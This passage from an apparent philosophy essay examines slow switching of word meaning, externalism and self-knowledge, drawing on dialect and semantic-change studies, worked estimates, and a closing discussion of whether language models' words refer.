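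Jackman then applies the idea to slow switching. John unknowingly moves from Earth to Twin Earth at age 12 and lives there for forty years. At 52 he says he remembers swimming in Lake Ontario when he was 11 and thinking that the water was freezing. If he has lost his old concept, as the replacement view implies, his word "water" means XYZ and he misremembers what he thought. Defenders of the addition view may say that he is using his old concept and remembers correctly.

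Jackman thinks that either could be right, depending on why John brings it up. If John is just reminiscing about his childhood, his belief that he really had that experience matters most, and his forty years of drinking and bathing in XYZ don't matter, so he is plausibly thinking about H2O. But if he and his family are discussing whether a lake they plan to visit, where he thinks he once swam, will be pleasant to swim in, the beliefs that matter include ones about XYZ, such as that there is a great lake full of water to the north and that his children always complain when they have to swim in cold water. It is then more plausible that "water" refers to XYZ in this conversation, and that he misremembers his earlier thought. He may sometimes even mean both liquids, for example if he says that ever since he was seven he has felt "off" all day unless he starts the morning by splashing cold water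 on his face.

John's beliefs about XYZ grow in number and importance with each year on Twin Earth, and they determine what he means more and more often. His older beliefs remain and occasionally outweigh the newer ones. The meaning of his word therefore does not switch on any particular day, and Jackman, like Heal, thinks the switch is never complete. The same would be true of the emigrant with the robins. She means the American bird when she asks a neighbour about the nest on the porch, but she may well mean the British one when she describes her parents' garden in England.

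A common objection to addition is that it lets people equivocate without being able to notice. Boghossian imagined an opera fan, Peter, who once met Pavarotti swimming in a lake in New Zealand. Peter was later moved to Twin Earth, where he hears Pavarotti's double sing. He reasons that Pavarotti once swam in that lake, that the singer he heard yesterday is Pavarotti, and that yesterday's singer therefore once swam there. If "Pavarotti" refers to a different man in each premise, the argument is invalid, although it seems valid to Peter. Jackman replies that a single piece of reasoning takes place in a single context, so the name must refer to the same man throughout. Peter's argument is then valid, but one of its premises is false.

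Jackman's view complicates the distinction between slow and quick switches, because it allows what a speaker means by a word to change from one conversation to the next. His example is Burge's patient, whom he calls Bert. When Bert tells his doctor that his arthritis has spread to his thigh, he may mean arthritis, because medical knowledge is what counts there. When he tells his brother that his arthritis is too bad for him to mow the lawn, he may mean the broader category, tharthritis, because what counts is that his leg hurts. Both conversations could take place on the same afternoon. By the same reasoning, someone could use "pragmatist" in the philosophers' sense in a seminar and in the everyday sense at dinner afterwards.

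Ludlow might welcome this, since it implies that what people mean varies unnoticed much more often than slow switching could occur. But it supports a weaker conclusion than his. A change of company affects what a speaker means only if it changes which of her own beliefs matter most. A newcomer who cares about practical people and not at all about the doctrine could sit through the seminar without changing what she means. She also keeps access to both meanings. She is more like someone talking about Frank's two mothers than like Oscar, and few people would say that the word "mother" keeps switching.

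### The internalist's unnoticed changes

Jackman argues in *Deference and Self-Knowledge* that internalists must accept many more unnoticed changes of content than externalists, though critics of externalism treat such changes as a problem for it. Internalists deny that a thinker's surroundings help to determine content. When Bert's doctor tells him that arthritis occurs only in the joints, externalists can say that he had the same concept all along and has given up a false belief about arthritis. Internalists typically say that before the visit he had his own concept, tharthritis, and a true belief about it, and that he acquired the standard concept by accepting the correction.

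If asked whether he had recently been thinking with a slightly different concept, Bert would presumably say no and add that he used to be wrong about his thigh. On the internalist's account, he is therefore mistaken about what he believed an hour ago, although he has forgotten nothing. Boghossian had used this kind of mistake against externalists, and here it arises without any travel.

Few people settle abroad, but nearly everyone accepts correction about words from doctors, teachers, mechanics and better-informed friends. On the internalist's view, each such correction changes a concept, so these changes are much more common than those that follow a move abroad. If the counterfeit-coin reasoning works, correction is so common that rival concepts would be relevant alternatives even for people nobody has corrected yet.

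Akeel Bilgrami has suggested an internalist reply, that people who defer see their old way of speaking as badly suited to communication and do not think of their old beliefs as false. In Jackman's later terms, this treats all deference as pragmatic. The reply fits the immigrant with her biscuits, who knows that she has changed how she talks. Jackman finds it implausible as a general account of people's psychology, and it does not fit Bert, who thinks that he has learned something about his leg.

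Jackman also thinks the two sides have to explain the mistakes differently. Biff thinks he still means the same plant because he doesn't know that British usage differs, which is an ordinary gap in his knowledge of the world. Bert has no comparable gap. On the internalist's account, he goes wrong about his own past belief just when he learns the relevant fact about arthritis.

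## How often do people's meanings change without their noticing?

Neither Ludlow nor his critics counted any switches. Bartholain's guess of a handful per lifetime is about the closest the debate comes to a number. A proper count would multiply four figures: how often people move between communities, how many words apply to different things in the two places, what share of those differences newcomers miss, and what share of the unnoticed words they then use long enough for the local use to settle. Nobody has measured the total, but demographers, linguists and psychologists have collected evidence relevant to each figure.

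### Moves between communities

Moves between countries are the easiest part to count. There were 304 million international migrants in 2024, up from an estimated 154 million in 1990, according to UN DESA's *International Migrant Stock 2024* (2025). The world's population also grew, so migrants' share of it rose only from 2.9% to 3.7% (Destatis, *304 million migrants worldwide*). The International Organization for Migration's *World Migration Report 2026* uses the same 2024 total.

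These statistics record country of birth or citizenship, not language. A Korean who arrives in Canada speaking no English and a Londoner who moves to Boston each count as one migrant, but only the Londoner arrives among people who use her own words slightly differently. The statistics also leave out people who move from Glasgow to London, change profession or join a church. Ludlow's argument depends mostly on changes like these, for which there are no comparable figures.

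### Words that differ, and whether newcomers notice

There is no agreed count of the words that mean different things in Britain and America. The nearest thing to one comes from psychologists who needed such words for experiments on accents. In *Accent modulates access to word meaning*, Cai, Gilbert and colleagues (2017) began with 44 candidates, including "bonnet", "flat" and "gas", and asked 32 British and 27 American people how familiar they were with each meaning. They kept 22 of the words and later tested another 28 candidates. They stopped when they had enough, but a deliberate search that produced 72 candidates suggests that the full number is in the dozens or low hundreds.

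Most of these words are poor candidates for slow switching. "Bonnet", for example, means a hat in American English and part of a car in British English, and anyone who confuses the two will soon find out. British people also know many of the American meanings before they go to the United States. British participants' average familiarity with the American meanings of the first 22 words was 4.5 on a scale from 1 to 7, although none had lived there for more than three months. Of the 57 British participants in the first experiment, 63% said they encountered American English every day. They were also more likely to think of a word's American meaning when they heard it in an American accent, so they were already adjusting to the speaker.

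Only 8% of the 63 American participants encountered British English daily, and the accent did not reliably affect which meaning they thought of. An American in Britain, like Ludlow's Biff, may therefore miss more differences than a British person in America.

Cai and colleagues' familiarity ratings are limited evidence about switching, because they chose only words whose two meanings were both somewhat familiar to both groups. A slow switch requires a word whose local meaning the newcomer doesn't know at all, so the experiment could include few such words.

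British listeners also know when Americans prefer a different word for the same thing. In *Holiday or vacation*, researchers recorded British people's brain activity as they listened to British and American speech. Words that didn't fit the speaker's dialect, such as "holiday" from an American, produced a stronger negative response about 700 milliseconds after the word. But knowing that Americans say "vacation" doesn't help a listener who has never learned that American robins are different birds from British ones.

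The best evidence about actual emigrants comes from interviews. Walker, in *Making Things Easier*, spoke to 19 English people living in Columbus, Ohio, and 21 Americans living in London. The English group had been in the United States for 15 years on average. The migrants had made most of the changes they described deliberately, because people had failed to understand them. They had learned to say "fries" for "chips" or "flashlight" for "torch", often in shops and restaurants, where strangers had no time to work out what they meant. One English migrant described "choosing the words to get through the conversation as fast as possible".

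This is the opposite of slow switching, since these speakers knew what they had changed and why. However, people can only tell an interviewer about changes they have noticed, and Walker accepts that people are not always aware of how they speak. The interviews show that misunderstandings reveal many differences between the dialects, but not what share they reveal.

Some differences may never cause a misunderstanding that anyone notices. Walker lists "quite" among the words whose meaning differs between Britain and the United States. Many British speakers take "quite good" to mean fairly good, while most Americans take it to mean very good. A British person and an American can use the phrase with each other for years without noticing that each is slightly wrong about how much the other liked a film.

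### How long a new use takes to settle

*Lasting effects of the COVID-19 pandemic on language processing* describes an experiment in which Jennifer Rodd and colleagues worked with the BBC to broadcast a radio programme that used words such as "ball" in their less common sense, here a formal dance. For a few hours afterwards, listeners were more likely to think of that sense when they met the word again. Longer exposure has a greater effect. In other experiments by Rodd's group, which Cai and colleagues cite, people's hobbies affected which meaning of a word they thought of first, in ways that reflected years of experience. Ludlow could use this to support his subgroup cases, but it concerns only which meaning comes to mind most easily, since a rower who hears "crab" and thinks of a bad stroke still knows that the word also applies to an animal.

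Changes in vocabulary build up over years abroad. In *Lexical preference in second dialect acquisition in a second language*, Gnevsheva, Szakay and Jansen (2022) asked four groups of people living in Australia to name objects whose Australian and American names differ, such as the bell pepper, which Australians call a capsicum. Native speakers of American English used the Australian words least of the four groups, but those who had spent a larger share of their lives in Australia used them more. In a companion study with 55 participants, *L2 speakers are more flexible than L1 speakers in second dialect acquisition*, Gnevsheva and Szakay report that people speaking a second language adapt to a new dialect more readily than native speakers do.

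These studies measure which word people use for a thing. An American who starts to say "capsicum" has a new word for the same vegetable, and she knows it. In a slow switch, she would keep the old word, but it would come to apply to a different thing.

Research on bilinguals comes closer to this, because it tests where people draw the boundaries of a word. For example, English speakers call a tall metal container of shaving cream a "can", but Chinese speakers may call it *píngzi*, the word they would use for a bottle. In *Native-likeness in second language lexical categorization reflects individual language history* (2014), Zinszer, Malt and colleagues asked Chinese learners of English in Beijing and Pennsylvania to name the objects in 67 photographs of cups, plates, bowls and similar dishes in both languages. Years in the classroom made the learners' English naming less like that of native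 speakers, even among those who had since spent a long time in an English-speaking country. They also summarise a 2003 study by Barbara Malt and Steven Sloman of 68 bilinguals living among English speakers. Time spent there predicted native-like naming better than years of studying English did, and once the researchers accounted for this, the age at which people had started made no difference.

Most externalists would say that these learners were getting better at English and that the meanings of their words had not switched. A learner who calls the shaving-cream can a "bottle" is like Burge's patient who thinks he has arthritis in his thigh. She defers to English speakers, so her word already applies to what they call bottles, and she has a false belief about what those are.

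A change in someone's first language would be better evidence of a switch, and researchers have found some. Greek speakers have separate basic words for darker blue (*ble*) and lighter blue (*ghalazio*). Sorokina (2012) describes a 2009 study by Panos Athanasopoulos in which Greek–English bilinguals rated how similar pairs of blue shades looked. Their judgements had moved towards those of English speakers, and more so the longer they had stayed abroad. Nobody decides to make a change like this, and few people would notice it. But these ratings don't show that the words changed meaning. A Greek emigrant who sees the two blues as more alike may still mean by *ble* what other Greek speakers mean. If so, she has become worse at applying the word, but its content has stayed the same.

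### A worked estimate

The figures in this estimate are assumptions chosen to illustrate how the factors combine. The example is a British woman who moves to Ohio at 31 and stays for 15 years. That age and length of stay are the averages for the English migrants in Walker's interviews. She moves once, so the first factor is 1. The last factor applies only to words whose difference in meaning she has missed.

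| Factor | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moves to a new community | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Words that apply to different things there | 50 | 100 | 200 |
| Share of those differences that she never notices | 1% | 5% | 20% |
| Share of the unnoticed words that she uses enough for the local use to settle | 10% | 20% | 50% |
| Words that switch | 0.05 | 1 | 20 |

On the middle assumptions, an emigrant misses the difference in five of the 100 words, and her meaning switches for one of those five. The estimates range from one switched word for every twenty emigrants on the low assumptions to twenty words for each emigrant on the high ones. Even twenty words is a tiny fraction of an adult's vocabulary of tens of thousands.

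The share of differences that she never notices affects the result most. If the other factors stay at their middle values, raising this share from 1% to 20% raises the result from 0.2 words to 4. Varying the number of words that differ changes the result only from 0.5 to 2, and varying the share that settles changes it only from 0.5 to 2.5. The share she never notices also has the weakest evidence, because people cannot report in interviews what they have missed. Researchers could test this directly by asking long-settled emigrants to pick out pictures of robins, or to say how good a "quite good" meal was, and then asking whether they thought people in their old country would answer differently.

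The last factor is probably low, because other people have the most chances to correct her on the words she uses most. For its meaning to change without her noticing, a word has to come up often without ever causing a misunderstanding, and few words do. "Pants" comes up so often that she would notice the difference, while "chicory" comes up too rarely for its meaning to shift to the local one.

The last factor also depends on which theory of switching is right. If a switch is never complete, as Heal and Jackman hold, the factor is zero, and so is the number of switches. If gaining a second concept counts as a switch, as defenders of conceptual addition think, the factor could be well above 20%.

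One emigrant's result is little evidence about people in general. If all 304 million migrants switched one word each, that would be about one switched word for every 27 people in the world, and most migrants are not in this woman's position. The rate would be far higher if changing jobs or joining a club counted as a move, because nearly everyone does such things several times. The rate for the whole population could therefore depend even more on which moves count than on whether people notice the switches.

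### Differences between people who have not moved

The estimate might seem to start too low, because people in the same town already mean different things by the same words. In *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023) tried to measure how much people's concepts differ. They recruited 1,799 people in the United States and asked half about animals and half about American politicians. Each person saw 36 pairs and chose which member of each pair was more similar to a single target, for example which of two other animals was more similar to a finch. They also guessed how many people out of 100 would agree with each answer.

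Participants gave the same answer to a repeated question 88% of the time, but two different people agreed only about half the time. Marti and colleagues then used a statistical method that groups people with similar patterns of answers and adds a new group only when the data justify it. They concluded that at least ten to thirty versions of each concept exist in the population, even for common nouns. The chance that two people shared a concept ranged from about 14% to 70% across animals and from 13% to 33% across politicians. A second experiment, in which 1,000 people answered questions such as whether a finch is smart, found a similar number of groups.

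However, these are not differences in content as externalists understand it. Two people may disagree about whether a finch is more like a penguin or a whale, but both use "finch" for finches and would accept correction from an ornithologist. *Avoiding Conflict* connects this variation with Putnam's division of linguistic labour. People who do different work know different amounts about the things their shared words apply to, but they can still talk about the same things, as Putnam and a forester can about elms.

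The guesses about agreement are more relevant to slow switching. Participants tended to think that about two-thirds of other people would agree with them, almost regardless of how many really did. Many thought they were in the majority when almost nobody shared their answer. This gives some support to a higher figure for unnoticed differences, since a newcomer who assumes that everyone understands a word as she does has no reason to check. But participants were guessing about strangers whose answers they never saw, while an emigrant talks to her neighbours every day and can sometimes tell from their puzzled looks that they understand a word differently.

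Usage can also change around people who stay at home. In *Semantic change in adults is not primarily a generational phenomenon*, Kamath, Yang and colleagues (2025) analysed more than 7.9 million speeches given in the US Congress between 1873 and 2010. They used a language model to sort the uses of 81 words into 163 senses and tracked how common each sense was among speakers of different ages. "Monitor", for instance, once mainly meant a type of warship and later mainly meant to observe.

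The age effect would have been 1 if older members had kept the usage of their youth, and 0 if all ages had changed together. It averaged 0.13, so a member twenty years older than a colleague took up a new sense only about two and a half years later. Adults evidently go on adjusting how they use words throughout their lives, even without moving anywhere.

Kamath and colleagues chose words that had probably changed, so their results do not give a rate for the vocabulary as a whole. They also did not test whether speakers noticed the changes. A senator who began to talk about monitoring elections presumably knew that he was no longer talking about warships. *Semantic Representations Are Updated Across the Lifespan Reflecting Diachronic Language Change* gives "tweet" as an example of a word whose new meaning older adults have had to learn, and they too know that the meaning is new. A slow switch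 without travel would need a smaller change, such as doctors gradually widening the definition of a disease while their patients keep using its name.

### What people call "water"

Counting switches also requires a way to tell when two groups are applying a word to different things. Putnam's example relies on chemical composition, since water is H2O and XYZ is not. In *Water Is Not H2O*, Malt (1994) tested whether the amount of H2O people think a liquid contains predicts whether they call it water. In four experiments, 159 undergraduates judged the amount of H2O in liquids that people call "water" and in liquids that they don't. Neither the presence of H2O nor its proportion, as participants judged them, accounted well for which liquids are called water. For example, participants thought that tea was 91% H2O and salt water 83%, yet salt water is a kind of water and tea is not.

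If what people call water depends partly on where a liquid comes from and what they do with it, XYZ arguably counts as water already, since it fills the lakes on Twin Earth and comes out of the taps. Oscar would then be right from his first morning there when he says that there is water in his glass, and his word would apply to XYZ without any switch. Tobia, Newman and Knobe found, in *Water is and is not H2O*, that people judge the liquid on Twin Earth to be water in one sense and not in another. On that view, Oscar's word could switch only in the sense that depends on what the liquid is made of. Koch and Wiegmann's readers, who judged that the reference of "water" changes after long use for a different liquid, may have had that sense in mind.

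Externalists have a good reply to Malt. She tested whether people's beliefs about H2O determine what they call water, but Putnam's theory doesn't require anyone to have such beliefs, and in 1750 nobody did. His theory also allows other reasons for not calling something water. According to *Is H20 a Liquid* (2023), dirty or scalding water does not refute someone who says that water is refreshing, because the context makes clear that the speaker means normal cases, even if "water" has no second, narrower meaning. Similarly, people may avoid calling tea "water" just because "tea" is more informative.

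Still, Malt's results make it harder to argue, as Butler did with colas and pizzas, that slow switches are common because what things are made of varies from place to place. If hidden composition only partly decides whether people call something water, it probably matters even less for pizza. Malt's results have little bearing on the case of "robin" and the emigrant, whose American neighbours visibly use that word for a different bird.

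## If switching is common, do people know their own thoughts less well?

Even if Ludlow is right that slow switches happen often, it does not follow that people fail to know what they are thinking. Warfield and Ludlow debated whether it does in *Analysis* in 1997, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises their exchange.

Warfield argued that common switching would not make externalism incompatible with knowing one's own thoughts by reflection. However common switches were on Earth, both could still be true in a world where nobody travels and all the neighbours use their words alike. So a high rate of switching here would show only that they are not both true in our world.

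In his two-page reply, *On the relevance of slow switching* (1997), Ludlow said that it is troubling enough if externalists cannot actually have armchair self-knowledge. Warfield is right about the logic, but Ludlow's question is the one that matters for judging how well real people know their own minds.

Warfield's point also protects externalism less than it may seem to. Boghossian took it for granted that people know their own thoughts, and asked how externalists could explain it. He never meant to show that people lack this knowledge, as Gallegos (2015) stresses in *Why Privileged Self-Knowledge and Content Externalism Are Compatible*. Someone equally confident that people know their own thoughts could argue that externalism is false, because they would not know them if externalism were true and switching were this common. Pointing to a possible world where switching is rarer does not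 answer that argument. An externalist who accepts that switching is common must either deny that it makes twin concepts relevant alternatives for everyone or deny that relevant twin concepts take self-knowledge away.

### From one traveller to everyone

Gerken (2009), in *Conceptual Equivocation and Epistemic Relevance*, takes the first course. He considers switches that lead a blameless thinker to equivocate, that is, to use one word for two different things in a single piece of reasoning. He argues that the story of Biff and the salad greens does not support the general claim that such cases are prevalent and epistemically relevant. He also thinks that the general claim, if true, could affect not only self-knowledge but also what people learn by inference, from memory and from one another's testimony.

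One case is weak evidence that switching is common, because everything that makes Biff's word switch would have to be true again for the next word and the next person. Ludlow could answer that switching only has to be common enough to be worth ruling out in every case, as forgery is for coins when there are many fakes. But the rate of switching depends enormously on what we count.

Some invented numbers show how much. Imagine a street in Ohio with 25 residents, each with a vocabulary of 20,000 words. One is a British emigrant. Forty of her words differ in meaning between Britain and America, and 20 of those, including "chicory", have switched without her noticing. (This deliberately favours Ludlow.) None of the other residents' words have switched.

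| What we count | Switched | Total | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The emigrant's words | 20 | 20,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Her words that differ across the Atlantic | 20 | 40 | 1 in 2 |
| All the words of everyone in the street | 20 | 500,000 | 1 in 25,000 |
| People who have switched at least one word | 1 | 25 | 1 in 25 |
| People whose word "water" has switched | 0 | 25 | 0 |

Every row describes the same street. Switching is a serious problem for the emigrant if the rate that matters is 1 in 2, but it seems safe to ignore if the rate is 1 in 25,000. Statisticians call the question of which rate to use a reference-class problem.

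Under Butler's test of what might easily have happened, the class that fixes relevance for "chicory" and "robin" is plausibly the list of 40 words. Even if the emigrant's word "chicory" had not switched, it might easily have done so, because her neighbours use it for the other plant. The same is true of the 20 words on the list that have not switched yet. If "robin" is one of these, it may switch after only a little more talk about birds.

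"Water" is not on the list, because nobody in Ohio uses it for a different liquid. The emigrant has no rival concept to pick up, so she can still know that she is thinking about water, however many of her words for vegetables have switched. Similarly, if forgers copy only two-pound coins, a shopkeeper can still know that she is holding a penny. The rate of 1 in 1,000 averages the words that are at risk with thousands that are not, so it is too low for the first group and too high for the second.

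If we keep narrowing the class in this way, it could end up containing only the emigrant's word "chicory" as she uses it today, and the rate would then be either 0 or 1. Theories that define knowledge in terms of reliable processes face a similar difficulty. *Agent-Relative Fallacies* points out that we can describe the same piece of reasoning as an instance of a reliable or an unreliable process. To limit the narrowing, we can reasonably define the class by what produces the switches. Long contact with people who use a word differently produces them, so the class should contain the words for which a speaker has such contact. This criterion is rough and leaves hard cases, such as a word that only one of her colleagues uses differently.

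Ludlow could also object that the emigrant doesn't know which 40 words are on the list, so as far as she can tell by reflection, "water" might be one of them. But Boghossian counts twin concepts as relevant even for a switched thinker who is unaware of them. As Gallegos quotes him, "Epistemic relevance is not a subjective concept." If relevance doesn't depend on what the thinker knows, the emigrant's ignorance of the list shouldn't make a twin concept relevant when the word isn't on it.

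If the class is set this way, the relevance claim does not hold for everybody's thoughts, but it does hold for some thoughts that have not switched. Warfield had conceded only that people who are actually switched may lack introspective knowledge. That concession does not cover the emigrant's 20 unswitched words, to which the relevance claim applies. The claim does not apply to her neighbours' thoughts unless the neighbours also move among people who use some of their words differently, as Ludlow thinks nearly everyone does. How far the problem spreads then depends on how many of those differences last long enough, and go unnoticed for long enough, to put a word at risk.

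### What the emigrant can still know

Even the words at risk may do little harm to people's knowledge of their own thoughts. Kevin Falvey and Joseph Owens argued in 1994 that externalists should separate two kinds of knowledge that the slow-switching argument conflates. The emigrant has knowledge of content if she knows that she is thinking that chicory is bitter. She has comparative knowledge of content if she knows that this thought is about one plant and not the other, or that it has the same content as a thought she had in England. Falvey and Owens gave up the claim that people have comparative knowledge by reflection alone, but kept the claim that they have knowledge of content. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, this concession has become standard among externalists.

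The case for keeping knowledge of content rests on a difference between the emigrant's belief about her own thought and Henry's belief about the barn. If Henry drove past a façade, he would still believe that he was looking at a barn, and he would be wrong. The façades matter because they make this error possible. If the emigrant had been thinking about the other plant, her belief about her own thought would have been different too, and still true, because a self-verifying judgement of the kind Burge described takes its content from the thought it contains. Falvey and Owens concluded that the slow-switching argument fails if it depends on the principle that a knower must not be liable to keep the same belief when a relevant alternative is true, since the emigrant could not keep the same belief.

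This reply has an advantage over Warfield's because it does not depend on how common switching is. If Falvey and Owens are right, twin concepts could be relevant alternatives for every word and people would still know what they were thinking as they thought it. The counterfeit-coin comparison would then fail at a different point from the one discussed above, because a thinker who uses a twin concept does not form a false belief about her thought, unlike a shopkeeper who takes a fake coin for a real one.

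Brueckner made the opposing case in 1990, in a passage quoted in *Deference and Self-Knowledge*. He argued that anyone who knows she is thinking about water should also know that she is not thinking about twin water, and she doesn't know that. Jackman gives the usual answer, that people know their parents when they see them even though they couldn't tell them from duplicates on Twin Earth. This answer works only as long as the duplicates stay on Twin Earth. In the case of the emigrant's word "chicory", every shop in town sells the duplicate, so the defence has to be that her belief about her thought could not have been false.

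Whether that is enough depends on what knowledge requires. In *Reliabilism and Privileged Access*, Michaelian (2009) argues that people have privileged access to their thoughts if knowledge is true belief from a reliable process. On this account, introspection is reliable in the relevant sense, and nobody has to compare one environment with another. In *Semantic Externalism, Self-Knowledge, and Slow Switching*, Mulnix (2011) reaches the opposite conclusion for theories on which something inside the thinker must justify the belief. The emigrant's inner state would be the same whichever plant she was thinking about, so it is hard to see how that state could justify her belief that she is thinking about one rather than the other. Mulnix accepts that externalism fits with some weaker accounts of self-knowledge, but she gives reasons for preferring the more demanding ones.

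The emigrant seems to know something about her own thoughts, but less than people usually suppose they know about theirs. She is not guessing when she reports that she is thinking that chicory is bitter. She can tell this thought from the thought that lettuce is bitter, or from a wish for some chicory. But her belief about what she is thinking is safe from error partly because it rules out so little, like the lost hiker's belief "I am here now".

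The Stanford Encyclopedia also describes a proposal by the philosopher T. Parent that the size of the loss depends on the occasion. Whether we say that someone knows *what* she is thinking depends on our purposes, just as knowing who somebody is can mean knowing their name or recognizing their face. If the emigrant's husband asks what is on her mind, "chicory" is an adequate answer, and she knows it. If a botanist asks which of the two plants she has in mind, she can't say. On this proposal, common switching would reduce self-knowledge only for purposes that require telling the twin concepts apart.

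### When the thinker finds out

Everything so far assumes the thinker is unaware of the switch. In a 1988 passage that Mulnix quotes, Burge himself allowed that someone who later learned about the switches might need empirical information to say whether yesterday's thought was about water or twin water.

Sanford Goldberg used such an informed thinker in 1999 to press the argument against Falvey and Owens. Suppose someone tells Oscar that he has been moving between planets, and he then says, "I am thinking that water is scrumptious." His judgement is still self-verifying, but he knows that his sentence could express either of two thoughts, and he has no way to tell which. Goldberg held as a principle that a person in this position does not know the content of the thought. The argument needs no assumptions about memory, because it concerns what Oscar is thinking now.

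Brueckner again replied that Oscar lacks only comparative knowledge. Goldberg answered that this case is special. A person may be entitled to ignore possibilities that are remote or that he has never considered, but Oscar recognises two live interpretations of his own words, and Goldberg argued that even a lenient theory of knowledge should require him to rule one out. Brueckner published a further rebuttal in 2000, and the two did not reach agreement. Goldberg acknowledged that such a restricted case cannot show that externalism and armchair self-knowledge are entirely incompatible.

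Goldberg's reply has more force than Brueckner allowed, because it is odd to say that Oscar knows what he is thinking when he would sincerely answer "one of two things, and I can't tell which". But the reply also has the strange consequence that Oscar seems to know less about his own thought after learning a relevant truth than before. Goldberg argued in 2006 that externalists who deny self-knowledge whenever switches are relevant may be giving up too much, since many people share Descartes's conviction that they would know what they were thinking even if a demon were deceiving them about everything outside their minds.

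In ordinary cases, the informed thinker has remedies that Oscar lacks. If a neighbour tells the emigrant that Americans and the British swap "chicory" and "endive", she can look up both plants and decide to follow American usage from now on. But she still won't know which plant she meant in a recipe she wrote down five years after arriving, when the word's meaning may already have switched. A dictionary can't settle that, so she would have to cook the dish to find out.

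General publicity about switching would not put everyone in Oscar's position either. A person who reads Ludlow and becomes convinced that some of her words have probably switched still has no rival interpretation of "water" to consider. Goldberg's principle applies to her only when she has a particular second meaning in mind and good reason to take it seriously. Bilinguals, lawyers and people who have just been laughed at in a shop for how they used a word can be in that situation, but most speakers are not in it with most words.

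### What it costs in reasoning

An example in *Agent-Relative Fallacies* suggests that a lack of comparative knowledge can matter outside philosophy. Suzy grows up partly in the United States and partly in Australia, at a time when "billion" still means a million million in Australia. She belongs to both communities equally, doesn't know exactly how many a billion is, and means by the word whatever the people around her mean. One summer in Australia, she reads in a newspaper that the US national debt is $13 billion, and her economics class confirms it. That winter, in the United States, she reads that Bill Gates is worth $53 billion. Both sentences are true as their writers meant them, but Suzy wrongly concludes from them that Gates could pay off the national debt.

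In American terms the debt is $13 trillion, about 245 times Gates's fortune. Yet each of Suzy's premises is true and comes from a good source. If anyone had asked her what she was thinking as she read either article, her answer would also have been true. She goes wrong because she assumes that the two beliefs concern the same unit, and she lacks the comparative knowledge to tell whether they do.

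Most reasoning relies on such knowledge. Whenever people combine something they learned last year with something they learned today, they assume that their words still mean the same. So Falvey and Owens concede more than it first appears, because they can defend Suzy's knowledge of each thought but not her right to draw conclusions from two of them together. An inference goes wrong in Suzy's way only if it depends on a switched word and mixes premises from before and after the switch, or from two communities. With 20 switched words in a vocabulary of 20,000, such mistakes should be rare.

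Some would deny that Suzy equivocates. Jackman would give "billion" the same meaning in both premises, as he does with "Pavarotti", which makes one premise false. If a switch replaces the old concept altogether, as Ludlow thought, a traveller who had settled permanently in America would no longer have the Australian concept to mix with the American one, but a belief she had stored in Australia would have become false without any new evidence. The mistake is in a different place on each of the three accounts, but the thinker reaches the same false conclusion about the national debt.

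Philosophers also disagree about what sort of mistake it is. *Agent-Relative Fallacies* counts Suzy's inference as a fallacy but finds no fault with her logical skill, and blames her a little for not checking what "billion" meant. If both countries had used the word in the American way, she could have read the same sentences and reasoned the same way without committing a fallacy, and the Australian newspaper would have been wrong. Stoneham (2003), in *On equivocation*, argues that equivocating is an epistemological error, not a logical one. That fits Suzy's case well, since practice with logic would not have helped her.

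Gerken went further in a 2013 book, *Epistemic Reasoning and the Mental*, and argued that equivocating reasoning can sometimes still give a person warrant, or rational support, for the conclusion. Madison explains one of Gerken's central examples in a review of the book. Peter remembers from Earth that some apples are red. After a long stay on Twin Earth, where a different fruit looks just like apples, he also believes that all "apples" are sweet. He infers that something is both red and sweet. The inference is invalid because the two premises are about different fruits, but Gerken thinks Peter is reasonable in drawing it, because his way of reasoning would have been valid in normal circumstances.

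Struble (2012), in *Common-Sense Rationalism about Univocal Reasoning*, defends a similar limit on the damage. He argues that in normal situations rational people can always avoid equivocating by reflection alone. They fail only when they are badly mistaken about what the things around them are and have no evidence of the mistake.

Both accounts rely on switches being abnormal, so their frequency matters even to those who accept what Falvey and Owens say about single thoughts. Madison complains that Gerken fails to say what makes circumstances normal, and the ordinary traveller shows why this matters. Emigrating is not unusual, and someone who has lived in Ohio for 15 years is not in strange surroundings. If "normal" just means usual, switching could become common enough that treating a word as constant would no longer be a reasonable habit. The habit is excellent if one word in a thousand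 switches, but poor if half of the 40 words on the emigrant's list do, although she would need to know the list to do anything about it.

The habit may already be poor in at least one activity, philosophy. Gerken suggested in 2009 that the risk of equivocation there is extraordinarily high. Philosophers give technical senses to common words, different groups give the same word different senses, and they usually have no plant or bank balance to check a conclusion against. If Gerken is right, Ludlow's example of "pragmatism" is realistic but unrepresentative, and philosophers who generalise from their own seminars will overestimate how often other people's words change meaning unnoticed.

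"Warrant" is a good example. Madison points out that Alvin Plantinga uses it for whatever turns a true belief into knowledge, while Gerken uses it for a kind of rationality that a person can have without knowledge. In a Gettier case, someone has a justified belief that is true only by luck. Warrant in Plantinga's sense rules out such luck, but people in Gettier cases have warrant in Gerken's sense. A student who learned the word from both writers without noticing the difference could accept both claims and wrongly conclude that nobody in a Gettier case is right by luck.

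## What would count as a slow switch in a language model?

Biff had a body, and neighbours and a greengrocer who could correct him, whereas a language model learns its words from text. Those words can switch reference only if they refer to something in the first place, and philosophers disagree about whether they do. Most of that debate leaves out retraining, so we have to infer what each theory implies about retraining from what the theory says about reference in general.

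A language model is a neural network that takes in text as short pieces, called tokens, and estimates which token comes next. Its weights are the numerical strengths of the connections between its units. In pretraining, developers run the network over an enormous body of text, and after each prediction an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the actual next token more likely. Further training adjusts the same weights. Koch's *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?* describes two further stages. Instruction training teaches the model to answer questions, since after pretraining alone it might follow "What is the capital of France?" with "What is the capital of Germany?". Human raters then judge its outputs, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the outputs they prefer more likely. Developers can later fine-tune the model on text from one field or organisation, or keep training it after release.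 A conversation with a user does not by itself change the weights.

### Do a model's words refer to anything?

Suppose ants crawling in the sand happen to trace the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete", and a student called Luke sends the same sentence in a text message. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, ask which of these a model's output resembles. The ants' trail isn't about anybody, but Luke's message is about the mathematician Peano. The sentence is false, because Gödel proved the theorem, and it is all Luke has ever read about Peano. He can still refer to Peano because he got the name from people whose use of it goes back to the man himself.

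A model whose training text includes the same sentence got the name from the same people. Mandelkern and Linzen argue that the words in the training text have natural histories that connect them to things in the world, and that a word's history settles what it refers to even if the speaker doesn't know that history. They therefore reject the common argument that models receive only strings of symbols, which could stand for anything.

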